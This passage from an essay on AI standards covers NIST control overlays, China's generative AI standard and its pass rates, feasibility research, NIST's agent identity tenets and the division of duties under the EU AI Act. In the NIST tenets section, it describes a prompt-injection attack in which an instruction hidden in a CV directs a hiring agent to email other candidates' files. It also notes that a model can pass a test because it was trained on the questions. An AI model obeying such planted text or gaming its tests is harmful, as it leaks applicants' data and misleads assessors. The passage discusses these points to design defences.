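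NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select controls for a particular kind of system and adjust them. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the first overlay, for AI that makes predictions. One of its two use cases is software that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening, similar to the hiring example. The outline covers 11 controls as examples and lists nearly 50 more that NIST might include.

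RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, is the only one of the 11 controls for which the outline suggests a parameter value. The catalogue leaves the organisation to decide how often to scan. The outline recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline (the steps that prepare data and feed it to the model), and otherwise at intervals the organisation chooses based on a risk assessment. It also points out parts of an AI system that an ordinary scan might miss, such as machine learning frameworks and model files.

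Suppose the employer scans its systems on the first of each month and the software company installs a substantially retrained model on the second. With only a monthly schedule, the new model could run for four weeks before anyone scanned it. Under the overlay's recommendation, the change would also trigger a scan. However, the value NIST suggests for the blank still leaves the organisation to decide which changes are "significant" and how long the regular intervals are.

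For the other ten controls, the outline adds only explanatory text. Under "least privilege", for example, it advises organisations to consider giving each automated service its own identity and access only to the data it needs. Under quality metrics, it says that organisations should not deploy a model that misses their metrics, but it lets them define those metrics. AU-11 is not on either list. The outline assumes that organisations have already implemented NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which includes AU-11, so it offers no advice on how long to keep an AI system's logs.

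The overlays are also about security, meaning the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so hiring software could resist every attack and still reject the wrong people. NIST planned to publish a full draft by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year (April to June). But NIST's project page, renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, lists nothing later than the January outline.

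### Fixing a number

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it is meant to help the authorities register these services, so providers have a strong reason to meet it.

The main text of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) contains two limits. Providers must sample each source of training data before and after collecting it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination, breaches of privacy, and unreliable content in services such as medical information. A pass rate can make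 censorship as easy to check as protection from discrimination, because it measures whether a provider met the objective, not whether the objective was good.

An appendix marked "for Reference" gives the sample sizes and some further pass rates:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, manual check | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
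| Training data, automated check | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model output, manual check | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model output, automated check | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Larger samples give more reliable results. If a model's true pass rate is 90%, a random sample of 1,000 questions will usually give a result within about two percentage points of it. With only 100 questions, the result could be off by six points, so a provider might pass by luck or by repeating the test until it passed.

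A model that refused every question would meet the requirement in the second-to-last row but be useless, so the last row limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions. These questions must cover subjects such as Chinese history, religious belief and gender, which a cautious provider might otherwise block entirely.

Even with fixed pass rates, the provider has a lot of influence over the test because it compiles the questions. The question bank for testing output must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider decides what the other 870 are about. Privacy could have as few as 20 questions, and a model that failed all of them would lose about one percentage point and could still pass comfortably.

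The standard also recommends that providers use a bank of risky test questions to improve their models. If the same questions appeared in the assessment, a model could pass because its developers had trained it on the answers. The appendix calls for monthly updates to the bank, which make this less likely but do not rule it out. CSET, the American centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so companies may still influence the rules that apply to them even when those rules set a fixed number.

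### One aim in four forms

A standards body could write any of these requirements for human oversight of hiring software:

**Author's illustration**

| Form | Possible requirement | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Set objective criteria for wrong rejections that no person reviews, estimate how many there are, and add oversight until the system meets the criteria | The criteria, the method of estimation and the oversight measures |
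| List | Choose from a second reader, random checks, appeals to a person and a way to stop the system, and justify each omission | Which controls to use, and the reasons |
| Blanks | A recruiter reviews every rejection with a score of X or more within Y days, before it goes out | The values of X and Y |
| Number | Recruiters find and reverse at least 90% of 300 wrong rejections that testers have planted | How to reach 90% |

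A standard can combine several ways of making an aim checkable. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for choosing controls from its list, and some of those controls leave details for the organization to fill in, such as the "planned intervals" for reviewing the AI policy. The Chinese standard requires a "convenient" way for users to stop a service from training on what they type, and suggests that this means at most four clicks. It lets the provider decide how many staff are enough to monitor the service.

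### What each form is good for

Organisations that have to meet the same number are the easiest to compare, but the comparison is fair only if they also take the same test. Under the Chinese standard they write their own questions, so a score of 93% at one company may reflect easier questions than 91% at another. Values that organisations fill in themselves, such as 90 or 365 days, are also easy to compare if someone publishes them. The process and list forms make comparison much harder. ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk assessments that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", but each organisation applies its own criteria, so the results are mainly comparable within one organisation over time.

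A required process leaves the most room for new methods because it applies to whatever system the provider builds. A numerical target lets providers find new ways to reach it but ties them all to one measure of success. For example, the Chinese pass rate for output measures what a model generates, so it would miss most of the danger from an AI agent that can delete files or send payments. Such an agent could do serious damage without generating any prohibited text.

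The two kinds of requirement divide the work differently between the company and the assessor. Reading 4,000 items of training data takes one person about 67 hours at a minute per item, and a small company has to read as many as a large one, but the assessor can check the result quickly. A process can take less work for a company with a simple system, since there is less to analyse, but the assessor has to follow all of the company's reasoning and needs enough expertise to notice when it is wrong.

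All four forms can be gamed. Companies can choose lenient criteria, write thin justifications for leaving out controls, fill blanks with whatever they already do, or train a model for the test. A gamed number is often harder to detect because it looks like independent proof, whereas an assessor can read and question a strange justification in a Statement of Applicability.

Research on regulation in other industries helps with choosing between the forms. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares rules that require companies to plan with rules that prescribe a technology or set a performance target. When companies are much alike, a regulator can find one technology that works and require everyone to use it. When the regulator can measure results easily, it can set a target and let companies decide how to reach it. Requiring companies to plan makes most sense when they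 differ a lot and results are hard to measure. One of its examples is food safety, where producers must identify where contamination could get in and monitor those points, because inspectors cannot test every item for every germ.

Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) apply this approach to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers, and compare management-based rules to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects other people only if someone holds it. They think regulators have to keep overseeing how companies manage their risks.

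AI systems differ in how hard their results are to measure. A tester can put a thousand questions to a chatbot in an afternoon. An employer using hiring software almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so the true rate of wrong rejections is hard to know, even when experienced recruiters re-read the applications. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, a fixed pass rate suits the chatbot better than the hiring software. Testers can still measure well whether recruiters catch planted errors, so a standard could set a required catch rate for those and require a process for the rest of the hiring problem.

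### Who should set the bar?

The main complaint about process standards is that they let companies choose their own acceptance criteria. A software company that already knows its rate of wrong rejections is 2.5% can adopt a criterion of 3%, and the analysis will then confirm that its product is acceptable. Requiring the criterion to be "objective" does not prevent this, because 3% is an objective figure. Just Security's warning that providers are in effect setting the standard could therefore remain partly true even after CEN and CENELEC finish prEN 18228.

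Defenders of process standards reply that no single threshold suits every use. Many harmless products could not meet an error limit strict enough for tumour-detection software, and a limit loose enough for film recommendations would be dangerous in a hospital.

This is a good reason to leave the number out of a general standard, but not out of every standard. Hiring systems have enough in common that a standard for hiring alone could set a minimum, much as the rule on criminal justice data does for audit records. CEN-CENELEC allows for something similar, saying in the draft's introduction that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems. A weaker remedy would be to make providers record their criteria before testing, and publish them. The company could still choose 3%, but not after seeing the result, and customers could compare that figure with a competitor's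 1%.

A minimum would do more for the applicant but would be harder to write. The drafters would first need evidence of how often good software and attentive recruiters make mistakes. Without it, they might pick a rate that no existing software could reach, or one so lenient that every product already met it.

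## How does anyone know that a requirement can be met?

Suppose the drafters of a hiring standard want recruiters to catch at least 90% of the wrong rejections they review. Before the drafters make this a requirement, somebody has to find out whether recruiters can do it. This work, called feasibility research, has to establish whether any control achieves the objective, whether anyone can measure its effect, and whether ordinary organisations can afford to run it.

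The answers can differ. Imagine a trial in which recruiters spend an hour on each application and catch 95% of the errors that testers have planted. The testers have shown that a control exists and measured how well it works. But the employer in the earlier example has 120 borderline rejections in one round of hiring, so reading them would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of a recruiter's time. At five minutes per application, the reading would take only ten hours, but the drafters would need another trial to find out how many errors recruiters catch at that speed.

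### Does a control exist?

An AI agent takes actions as well as producing text, such as sending emails, changing files or buying things for its user. A sensible control objective is that an agent can reach only the data its task needs, and that its owner can find out afterwards what it did. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* compared existing methods with aims like these, drawing on public comments and conversations with people in the field.

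Most of the basic controls exist for agents used inside a company. Each agent can have its own identity and a short-lived credential that gives access only to what the task requires. But people often skip these controls and share their own passwords with agents, so the records attribute the agents' actions to those people. Consumers' agents are a harder problem, because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to tell it from the customer.

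| Aim | Available in August 2026 | Still developing or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Know which agent acted inside a company | SPIFFE, which issues identities to running software, and OAuth 2.0, which lets software act for users without their passwords | Extensions for software that works across several systems |
| Tell a customer from the customer's agent | Little | Agent credentials tied to a user's identity, which the standards body FIDO is exploring |
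| Limit the damage from a stolen credential | Short-lived credentials, and a protocol that makes the holder prove a credential is its own | Wider use |
| Stop an agent from passing on too much authority | Rich Authorization Requests, which describe permissions in detail | Transaction Tokens, which would carry limits along a chain of agents |
| Keep human approval meaningful | Early good practice, such as approving a plan of actions in advance | Possibly any standard at all |

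A standards body could therefore require short-lived credentials now, but if it required every online shop to distinguish customers from AI agents acting for them, many shops would have no reliable way to comply.

### Can anyone measure its effect?

Many companies rely on a person to approve what an agent does. The number of approvals is weak evidence that this control works, because a careless user's log looks just like a careful user's, with a human approval beside every action. NIST warns that people learn to click "allow" without thinking when agents ask too often. Attackers already exploit the same weakness by flooding people with login prompts until they accept one. To measure how well the control works, a tester would have to include some requests that the user ought to refuse and count the refusals.

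The companies that build the most capable AI models have a similar problem. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies often don't clearly explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. A company might add a filter after a model passes a test of dangerous knowledge without knowing how much risk there was before the filter or how much remains.

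Showing that a requirement has been met is harder for AI than for most products, as Pouget and Zuhdi explain in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (2024). Engineers can divide ordinary software into simple parts and check each one against its specification, but they can't do this with most machine learning systems. They have to test the whole system and hope that the tests resemble the situations it will face in use. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless want requirements to be "objectively verifiable". For comparison, the European Commission's specifications for HIV tests set out how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should run them, what to record and which results are good enough.

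A requirement can also be measurable without being useful. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from a professional body for engineers. The standard defines five levels of transparency that an assessor can check objectively, but it does not link them to risk. A company that makes hiring software could prove that it had reached the second level and still not know whether applicants needed the fourth.

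### Turning the AI Act into test scores

*COMPL-AI*, which Guldimann and colleagues published in October 2024, was an early attempt to measure compliance with the Act itself. The team came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI evaluation. They translated six broad principles behind the Act, such as transparency and fairness, into technical requirements for language models. They matched these requirements to 27 existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method, and ran the benchmarks on 12 well-known models.

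The models did worst on robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. The benchmarks were also weak in these areas, so a poor score could be partly due to flaws in the test, and a good one could be misleading.

The Act sets no pass mark for any of these scores. Tests of a model alone also cannot measure whether people can oversee the finished system. A language model inside hiring software might do very well on all 27 benchmarks while the recruiter's screen hides the button for reversing a rejection.

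*COMPL-AI*'s ranking is out of date because newer models have replaced the ones it tested. It showed that researchers could turn part of the EU AI Act into repeatable tests, but no harmonised standard has given such scores legal effect.

### Can ordinary organisations afford it?

At the Authenticate 2026 conference, Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov described people with more than a hundred agents working for them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. If each of 100 agents asked for approval five times a day, and each request took 20 seconds to read, the user would spend nearly three hours a day on approvals. The control exists and testers could measure it, but few employers would pay for the time it takes.

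Effort also affects whether people use a control they already have. NIST reports broad agreement that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way of using an agent is also the easy way. Average purchase price is therefore a poor measure of affordability, because a free control that takes ten minutes to set up for each agent may cost a small company more than a paid one that works automatically.

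Feasibility studies often neglect operating costs because researchers can build a control without having to run it for years. SpruceID (2026), which makes digital identity software, commented on NIST's work on agents and asked it to compare the security, operating effort and scalability of two ways of giving agents authority. This is a good request, although SpruceID builds software for one of the two.

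### How the findings reach a standard

The earliest way to find out is to do research before drafting, which Europeans call pre-normative research. It supplies the test methods and data that drafters will need. For example, a trial could measure how many planted errors recruiters catch at different speeds. The research can also show drafters how little existing work they can build on. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined eight promising AI standards before CEN and CENELEC wrote most of theirs. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, it rated all eight as middling or poor in maturity and level of detail.

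Next, if someone funds a trial implementation, engineers build the control with real products and report what went wrong. When much remains uncertain, ISO and IEC can publish a technical specification, a forerunner of a full standard. By 2024, they had chosen this form for planned requirements on using AI in functions that keep people safe.

Public comment lets companies say that they cannot meet a draft's requirements, or cannot afford to. CEN-CENELEC also asks people who comment on prEN 18228, the draft on risk management, to report any relevant patents. If only one company's patented invention can meet a requirement, complying may be technically feasible but very expensive. When the draft was open for comment, nobody could estimate the full cost of complying, because some of its requirements come from prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight and was also unfinished.

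Feasibility matters again after a standard is published, because a provider that follows prEN 18228 has to consider the "state of the art", or accepted good practice, when judging whether a system is fit to sell. According to a note in the draft, the term does not necessarily include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage".

This protects providers from having to adopt every promising method in a new paper. But for some duties, the best methods are all experimental. The Act expects people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to interpret its output, so a recruiter may need to know why an applicant scored 52. When Pouget and Zuhdi wrote in 2024, AI researchers still disagreed about what counts as an effective explanation. A provider could reasonably argue that no explanation method was yet state of the art, and give recruiters only a general description of the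 software.

The legal duty remains, but it becomes weaker in practice. Article 8 of the AI Act requires systems to comply, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. This doesn't fully excuse a provider, because prEN 18228 still requires it to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the accepted methods leave too much risk, the provider should restrict the system's use or keep it off the market. But the provider also sets the criteria for acceptable risk, so it may never have to do either.

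The definition also gives companies a reason to wait. A method becomes accepted practice once enough organisations use it successfully, and until then nobody has to use it. A company that develops a better method may not want to share it, since its competitors would benefit and regulators might start to expect it. Publicly funded trials can solve this problem by producing results that everyone can see.

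### NIST's project on AI agents

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs trials of this kind. It builds example security systems in its laboratories from products already on sale and publishes guides to those systems. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at Authenticate 2026 that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such a project.

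For agents, it therefore first asked whether a project made sense. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) invited comments from 5 February to 2 April on the scope, value and technical feasibility of a demonstration. The paper proposed testing existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE on agents that companies use for office work, security and software development. It excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, which are harder to control.

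One of their questions was how to give an agent "least privilege", meaning only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what it will do. An engineer can list an ordinary program's tasks and permit only those. An agent that has to fill a vacancy by June might need the recruiter's calendar, then the salary table, then last year's applications. If the employer grants all this access in advance, the agent can do a lot of damage, but if the agent has to ask each time, the recruiter may stop reading the requests.

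NIST received about 650 emails in reply, most with dozens of pages attached. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) puts the number of formal responses at over 600. More commenters preferred adapting existing standards for agents than creating new ones. The number of responses shows interest, but it is weak evidence that a requirement can be met, since a company can describe a control in a letter without ever having run it.

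On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a blog post that sets out ten design principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. People should step in when the stakes rise. What an agent is allowed to do should be separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter.

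NIST expects organisations to combine the tenets. Its example is the "confused deputy" attack, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority that the attacker doesn't have. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in her CV telling the employer's agent to email her the other candidates' files. Four of the tenets' ideas would help:

- **Delegation:** the agent acts for one recruiter on one vacancy, so it has no authority over other vacancies.
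- **Least privilege:** it can read applications but cannot send files outside the company.
- **Policy separation:** the access rules are in separate software, where text in a CV cannot change them.
- **Deterministic decisions:** that software gives the same answer to the same request every time, however persuasive the CV is.

With only the first of these, the applicant could still get the files of everyone who applied for the same job.

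NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The tenets are therefore closer to control objectives than to requirements, and an assessor who required all ten now would be asking for some things that companies cannot yet buy. NIST plans to use the tenets to guide demonstrations with both companies' and consumers' agents, and will then publish a practice guide with example designs, build instructions and lessons learned. It also wants to share its findings with the bodies that write the underlying standards. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis.

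A single working demonstration proves that a control exists. It is less informative about cost, because NIST's engineers are specialists and a small company's only IT employee may not be. It can show whether the control is effective only if NIST attacks the systems it builds. In its demonstration of the hiring agent, NIST should include some CVs with hidden instructions and report how often those instructions succeed.

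### What a standards body can do when feasibility is doubtful

Standards usually address this by requiring a process. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that many AI standards concentrate on governance, transparency and human control because rigorous ways to verify machine learning are hard to develop. A process is nearly always feasible, since any company can set criteria and write down its reasons. But this also means that a company may do everything the standard requires and learn only that its risk is high and that it has no good way to reduce it.

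A staged target rises over time. For example, a hiring standard could require recruiters to catch 60% of planted errors from 2028 and 90% from 2030, with a review in 2029 of whether 90% is realistic. This gives companies a reason to invest before the deadline. However, if they expect the review to lower the target, they may do better by spending the money on lobbying.

A numerical threshold can also trigger an investigation instead of setting a limit. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could require further investigation when software that evaluates job candidates shows a consistent 20% disparity in scores between protected groups. A company can investigate a disparity even if nobody knows how to remove it, and the investigations would produce evidence for a stricter rule later.

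Finally, drafters can leave the requirement out or advise against using AI for that purpose. Leaving it out is better than including a requirement that everyone has to pretend to meet, but under the AI Act, providers then have a legal duty and no standard to help them meet it. IEC 61508-3, a 2010 standard for software in safety-critical systems, advises against using AI for some purposes because engineers cannot verify it in enough detail. This is inconvenient for a company with a good product, but safer than inventing a test that proves very little.

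### Who does the research, and who pays?

Governments fund some of this work, for example at NIST's laboratories and the Joint Research Centre. Companies contribute much of the practical knowledge, usually at their own expense, and many of them sell something that a standard could make compulsory. SpruceID wants NIST to test the kind of credentials that SpruceID's software handles. Forrest argued for checking for a live human face before an agent takes important actions, and iProov sells face verification. LatticeFlow AI could gain customers if regulators required tests like those in *COMPL-AI*.

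Their evidence may still be correct. A company that has installed a control at fifty banks knows things about it that a university doesn't. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members include large technology companies, banks and security vendors, told NIST that the identity systems agents depend on are "still maturing". Claiming they were ready would have helped its members sell them.

The bias is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask. Vendors study controls that they can sell, and the NCCoE builds its examples from commercial products, so a control that nobody sells is unlikely to get a trial. Giving a recruiter more time to read costs money but needs no product, so vendors have little reason to study how much time is enough. Rejected applicants would benefit most from such a study, but they are in no position to commission one. Public funders who want to correct the bias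 should pay for this kind of research first.

### Should standards follow practice or push it?

People who want standards to follow practice cite the record of existing standards. Ziosi and colleagues describe international risk management standards as the product of consensus and decades of use in high-stakes fields. A standard written before the evidence supports it could make everyone adopt a bad method, and the mistake might last, because ISO reviews its standards only every five years and IEC every three to twelve. It would also favour large companies, which can afford to experiment. NIST similarly argues that future protocols for agents should build on established identity standards.

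The opposite view is that current practice reflects what companies have had a reason to develop. Employers gain little from counting the good applicants they wrongly reject, so a standards body that waits for them to become good at it may wait forever. In the classic example of a requirement set ahead of practice, the US Congress in 1970 required carmakers to cut two of the main pollutants from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, although they had no proven way to do it. Regulators postponed the deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

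For agents, part of the dispute is whether existing access controls can meet the new requirements. One reader commented under NIST's August post that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. If this is right, better permissions will never be enough on their own. An agent authorized to edit a list of applicants can still delete the wrong applicant, even if its identity and credential are valid. NIST would probably agree in part, since its tenets also call for human involvement and records, but those mostly help if someone notices the mistake in time.

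I am persuaded that standards should demand more than current practice achieves where testers can measure the result. Congress could demand cleaner cars before anyone knew how to build them because laboratories could measure exhaust emissions. Similarly, a hiring standard could demand that recruiters catch more planted errors than they do now. But if it limited the true rate of wrong rejections, which is much harder to measure, companies could meet the limit by choosing a flattering estimate. In that case, the standards body should first push for better measurement, for example by requiring providers to have people re-read a random sample of rejected applications and publish the results.

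## Which organisation is responsible for which control?

A hiring standard could require people to re-read a random sample of rejected applications, but someone would still have to decide whether the employer or the software company provides those people. The employer has the applications and knows the job, while the software company knows how its product scores applications and can correct it. Most controls on AI systems raise the same difficulty, because the organisation that can change the system rarely sees how well it works in use.

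A longer supply chain makes this worse. Suppose the hiring software relies on a general-purpose language model, which the software company reaches through a cloud platform. The model's developer can retrain it but doesn't know that this employer is recruiting nurses. The employer does, and may also know that many applicants use a two-column CV template from the local nursing college. But if the software misreads that template, the employer cannot repair the model and can only have its recruiters read more applications.

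Workarounds like this waste time. If 200 employers each re-read 50 low-scoring applications at five minutes per application, they spend about 830 hours looking for a fault that the software company could correct once. But the company may never hear of the template unless an employer reports it. Any division of controls must therefore also specify who reports what to whom.

### How the AI Act divides the work

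For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives most of the duties to the provider. Under Article 16, the software company must make sure its product meets the Act's requirements on subjects such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It must also run a quality management system, complete the conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that the product meets the requirements), register the product, and correct it if it does not comply. Article 26 gives the deployer a shorter list of duties, mostly about how it uses the system. For hiring software, both lists start to apply in December 2027.

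| Subject | The software company (provider) | The employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Builds in the means to understand, override and stop the system | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to use them |
| Data | Checks the data used to train and test the system | Makes sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
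| Logs | Makes the system record events, and keeps the logs under its control | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Faults in use | Collects information on performance after sale and corrects faults | Monitors the system, and reports risks and suspends use when necessary |
| People affected | Explains the system to the employer | Tells applicants that it uses the system |

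Who keeps the logs can depend on the phrase "under its control". If the hiring software runs on the software company's servers, the employer may hold no logs itself and will need a contract that lets it see the software company's logs.

Article 13 connects the two lists by requiring the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures the deployer should take. If the software company knows that two-column CVs cause errors, it should include this in the instructions. Article 26 then requires the employer to follow those instructions when using the system, so what the provider writes partly determines the employer's duties.

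The software company also depends on its own suppliers. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply, but the Act does not prescribe the contents in detail.

Yoo (2026) argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that standards should establish which company in the supply chain performs which function, and what each has to disclose to the next. Yoo wants suppliers to reveal where their training data came from, what range of cases it covered, how much of it was synthetic (generated by a computer) and how they tested the model. He thinks model cards, the short descriptions developers often publish with their models, typically contain too little of this information. A model trained mainly on graduates' CVs may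 judge nurses' CVs badly, and a software company using the model cannot anticipate this if it doesn't know what the model was trained on.

Suppliers have reasons to resist disclosure. Yoo acknowledges that fully describing a model's defences would help attackers, and that documenting very large datasets is burdensome. In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued to block a Californian law on disclosing training data, arguing that the law forces companies to give up trade secrets.

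### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company can move from the short list of duties to the long one without meaning to. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- **It puts its own name on the system.** An employer might rebrand the hiring software and supply it to its franchisees.
- **It makes a substantial modification.** This means a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects whether the system complies. Retraining the scoring model on the employer's own past decisions could qualify. Widening the band of scores that a recruiter reviews normally would not, if the provider designed the band to be adjustable.
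- **It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.** A manager might ask a general chatbot to rank 80 applicants.

The chatbot is the easiest way for an employer to become a provider by accident. The employer can write the prompt in a few minutes, but it may then need technical documentation, a risk management system and a conformity assessment for a product it did not build and cannot inspect.

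The rule makes sense because the chatbot's developer did not design or test it for hiring, and without Article 25 nobody would have to. The original provider must normally give the new one the necessary information and reasonable technical help. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the employer to meet all the duties without the developer's help.

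### One control in four pairs of hands

The chain behind the hiring software involves more than two roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary catalogue of controls in 18 domains, divides the work among cloud infrastructure companies, model providers, orchestrated service providers (which run the platforms that connect models to business software), application providers and AI customers. In June 2026, the Alliance released guidelines for version 1.1 on how each kind of company should carry out its part.

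GRC-15, on human supervision, is the control closest to the second reader in the hiring example. Its basic text is the same for everyone and requires measures that ensure human oversight and control of the AI system. The guidelines then distribute the work:

| Role | In the hiring example | Part of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Developer of the language model | Supply tools that explain the model's decisions, and have a person approve updates that affect high-risk decisions |
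| Orchestrated service provider | The cloud platform | Build in points where a person can override an automated decision, and give supervisors a live dashboard |
| Application provider | The hiring software company | Like the other three, set checkpoints for high-impact decisions, keep records of overrides, and allow for appeals |
| AI customer | The employer | Decide which scores or risks trigger a human review, then assign and train the reviewers |

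Suppose a job application scores 52, and the employer has decided that a recruiter must read it before it can be rejected. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommend setting "threshold criteria" for such reviews, based on, for example, a confidence score. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) make the platform responsible for pausing the rejection while she reads. The software company designs the recruiter's screen and records her decision. She needs some account of where the score came from to judge whether it is a mistake, and Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) assign the explanatory tools to the model's developer.

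If any of the four does nothing, the control fails or becomes much weaker. Without the pause, the applicant receives the rejection before the recruiter has opened the file. The recruiter can still read the CV without the explanation, but may not realise that the software skipped half of it.

The control on bias, GRC-11, divides power less evenly. The model provider tests its data and model for fairness, and the platform sends an alert if a retrained model has become less fair. The customer can ask for the provider's test results, compare them with its own ethical standards, commission an outside audit and make fairness a condition of buying. These rights are useful to a hospital group with 40,000 employees, but a dental practice that asks a large developer for its fairness test results may not get an answer.

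### Two older ways to share out controls

Information security and auditing had to divide controls between organisations long before AI safety did. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, classifies each control by who runs it and how many systems it covers.

A common control protects several systems, which "inherit" it. For example, one team might run a central login service that protects the employer's payroll, email and hiring software. A system-specific control, such as the recruiter's check of doubtful rejections, serves one system and is the responsibility of that system's owner. A hybrid control is part common and part system-specific. For example, the IT department might store logs for the whole company while the hiring team decides what its software records.

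Sharing the login service means that nobody has to build or assess it three times, but one failure can expose every system that relies on it. The risk with hybrid controls is harder to notice. The hiring team may see "logging" on the list of inherited controls and assume that the IT department does all of it. Applicants' scores could then never reach the central store, even though it keeps everything it receives for a year.

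Auditors have a way to show which controls a supplier leaves to its customers. When a company relies on an outside service, for instance to run its payroll, it often receives a report from an auditor who has examined the supplier's controls. The report lists "complementary user entity controls", the controls the supplier assumed its customers would have when it designed the service. The supplier can't meet its control objectives without them.

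Suppose the software company has the objective that only authorised people can change the review band. Its software checks each user's permissions, and the auditor finds that this check works. The auditor's report also lists a control for the employer, its customer, which is to cancel the accounts of staff who leave. If the employer forgets, a former recruiter can still log in and raise the band's floor from 50 to 58, so the objective fails even though the software company's control works as the auditor described.

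The auditor does not normally test the customer's controls, because the report covers the supplier. The customer therefore has to assign each control on the list to a named person. The Cloud Security Alliance's customer guidelines similarly include defining where the provider's responsibility for implementing and checking security controls ends and the customer's begins.

An AI supplier's list of what its customers must do would probably be longer than a payroll company's. A payroll customer mainly has to send correct data and manage its accounts. An employer using hiring software also has to use it for the right jobs, notice when its scores start to drift, and employ recruiters who are willing to disagree with its scores. The instructions under Article 13 of the AI Act serve much the same purpose as the auditor's list, but the Act obliges the deployer to follow them.

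### Who is responsible inside a company?

An organisation that has accepted a control still has to assign the work to someone. The matrix's governance control, GRC-06, recommends a table that records who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for the result, and whom to consult or inform. The table should include outside partners. For a change to the review band, the employer might make its systems manager responsible and its head of recruitment accountable, consult a lawyer, and inform the software company.

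The most detailed European text on this subject applies to the developers of the most capable models. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes major accidents and loss of control over AI. The *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission, describes one way to meet these duties. The chairs of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them.

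Measure 8.1 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the code to allocate four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks from the models and the response to serious incidents | The head of research or of product, and the managers below them |
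| Support and monitoring | Helping with this work and checking on it, including by conducting risk assessments | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Banks and many other large companies use a similar arrangement, often called the three lines of defence. The people who run a business activity manage its risks, specialists help and challenge them, and internal auditors report to the board independently of both.

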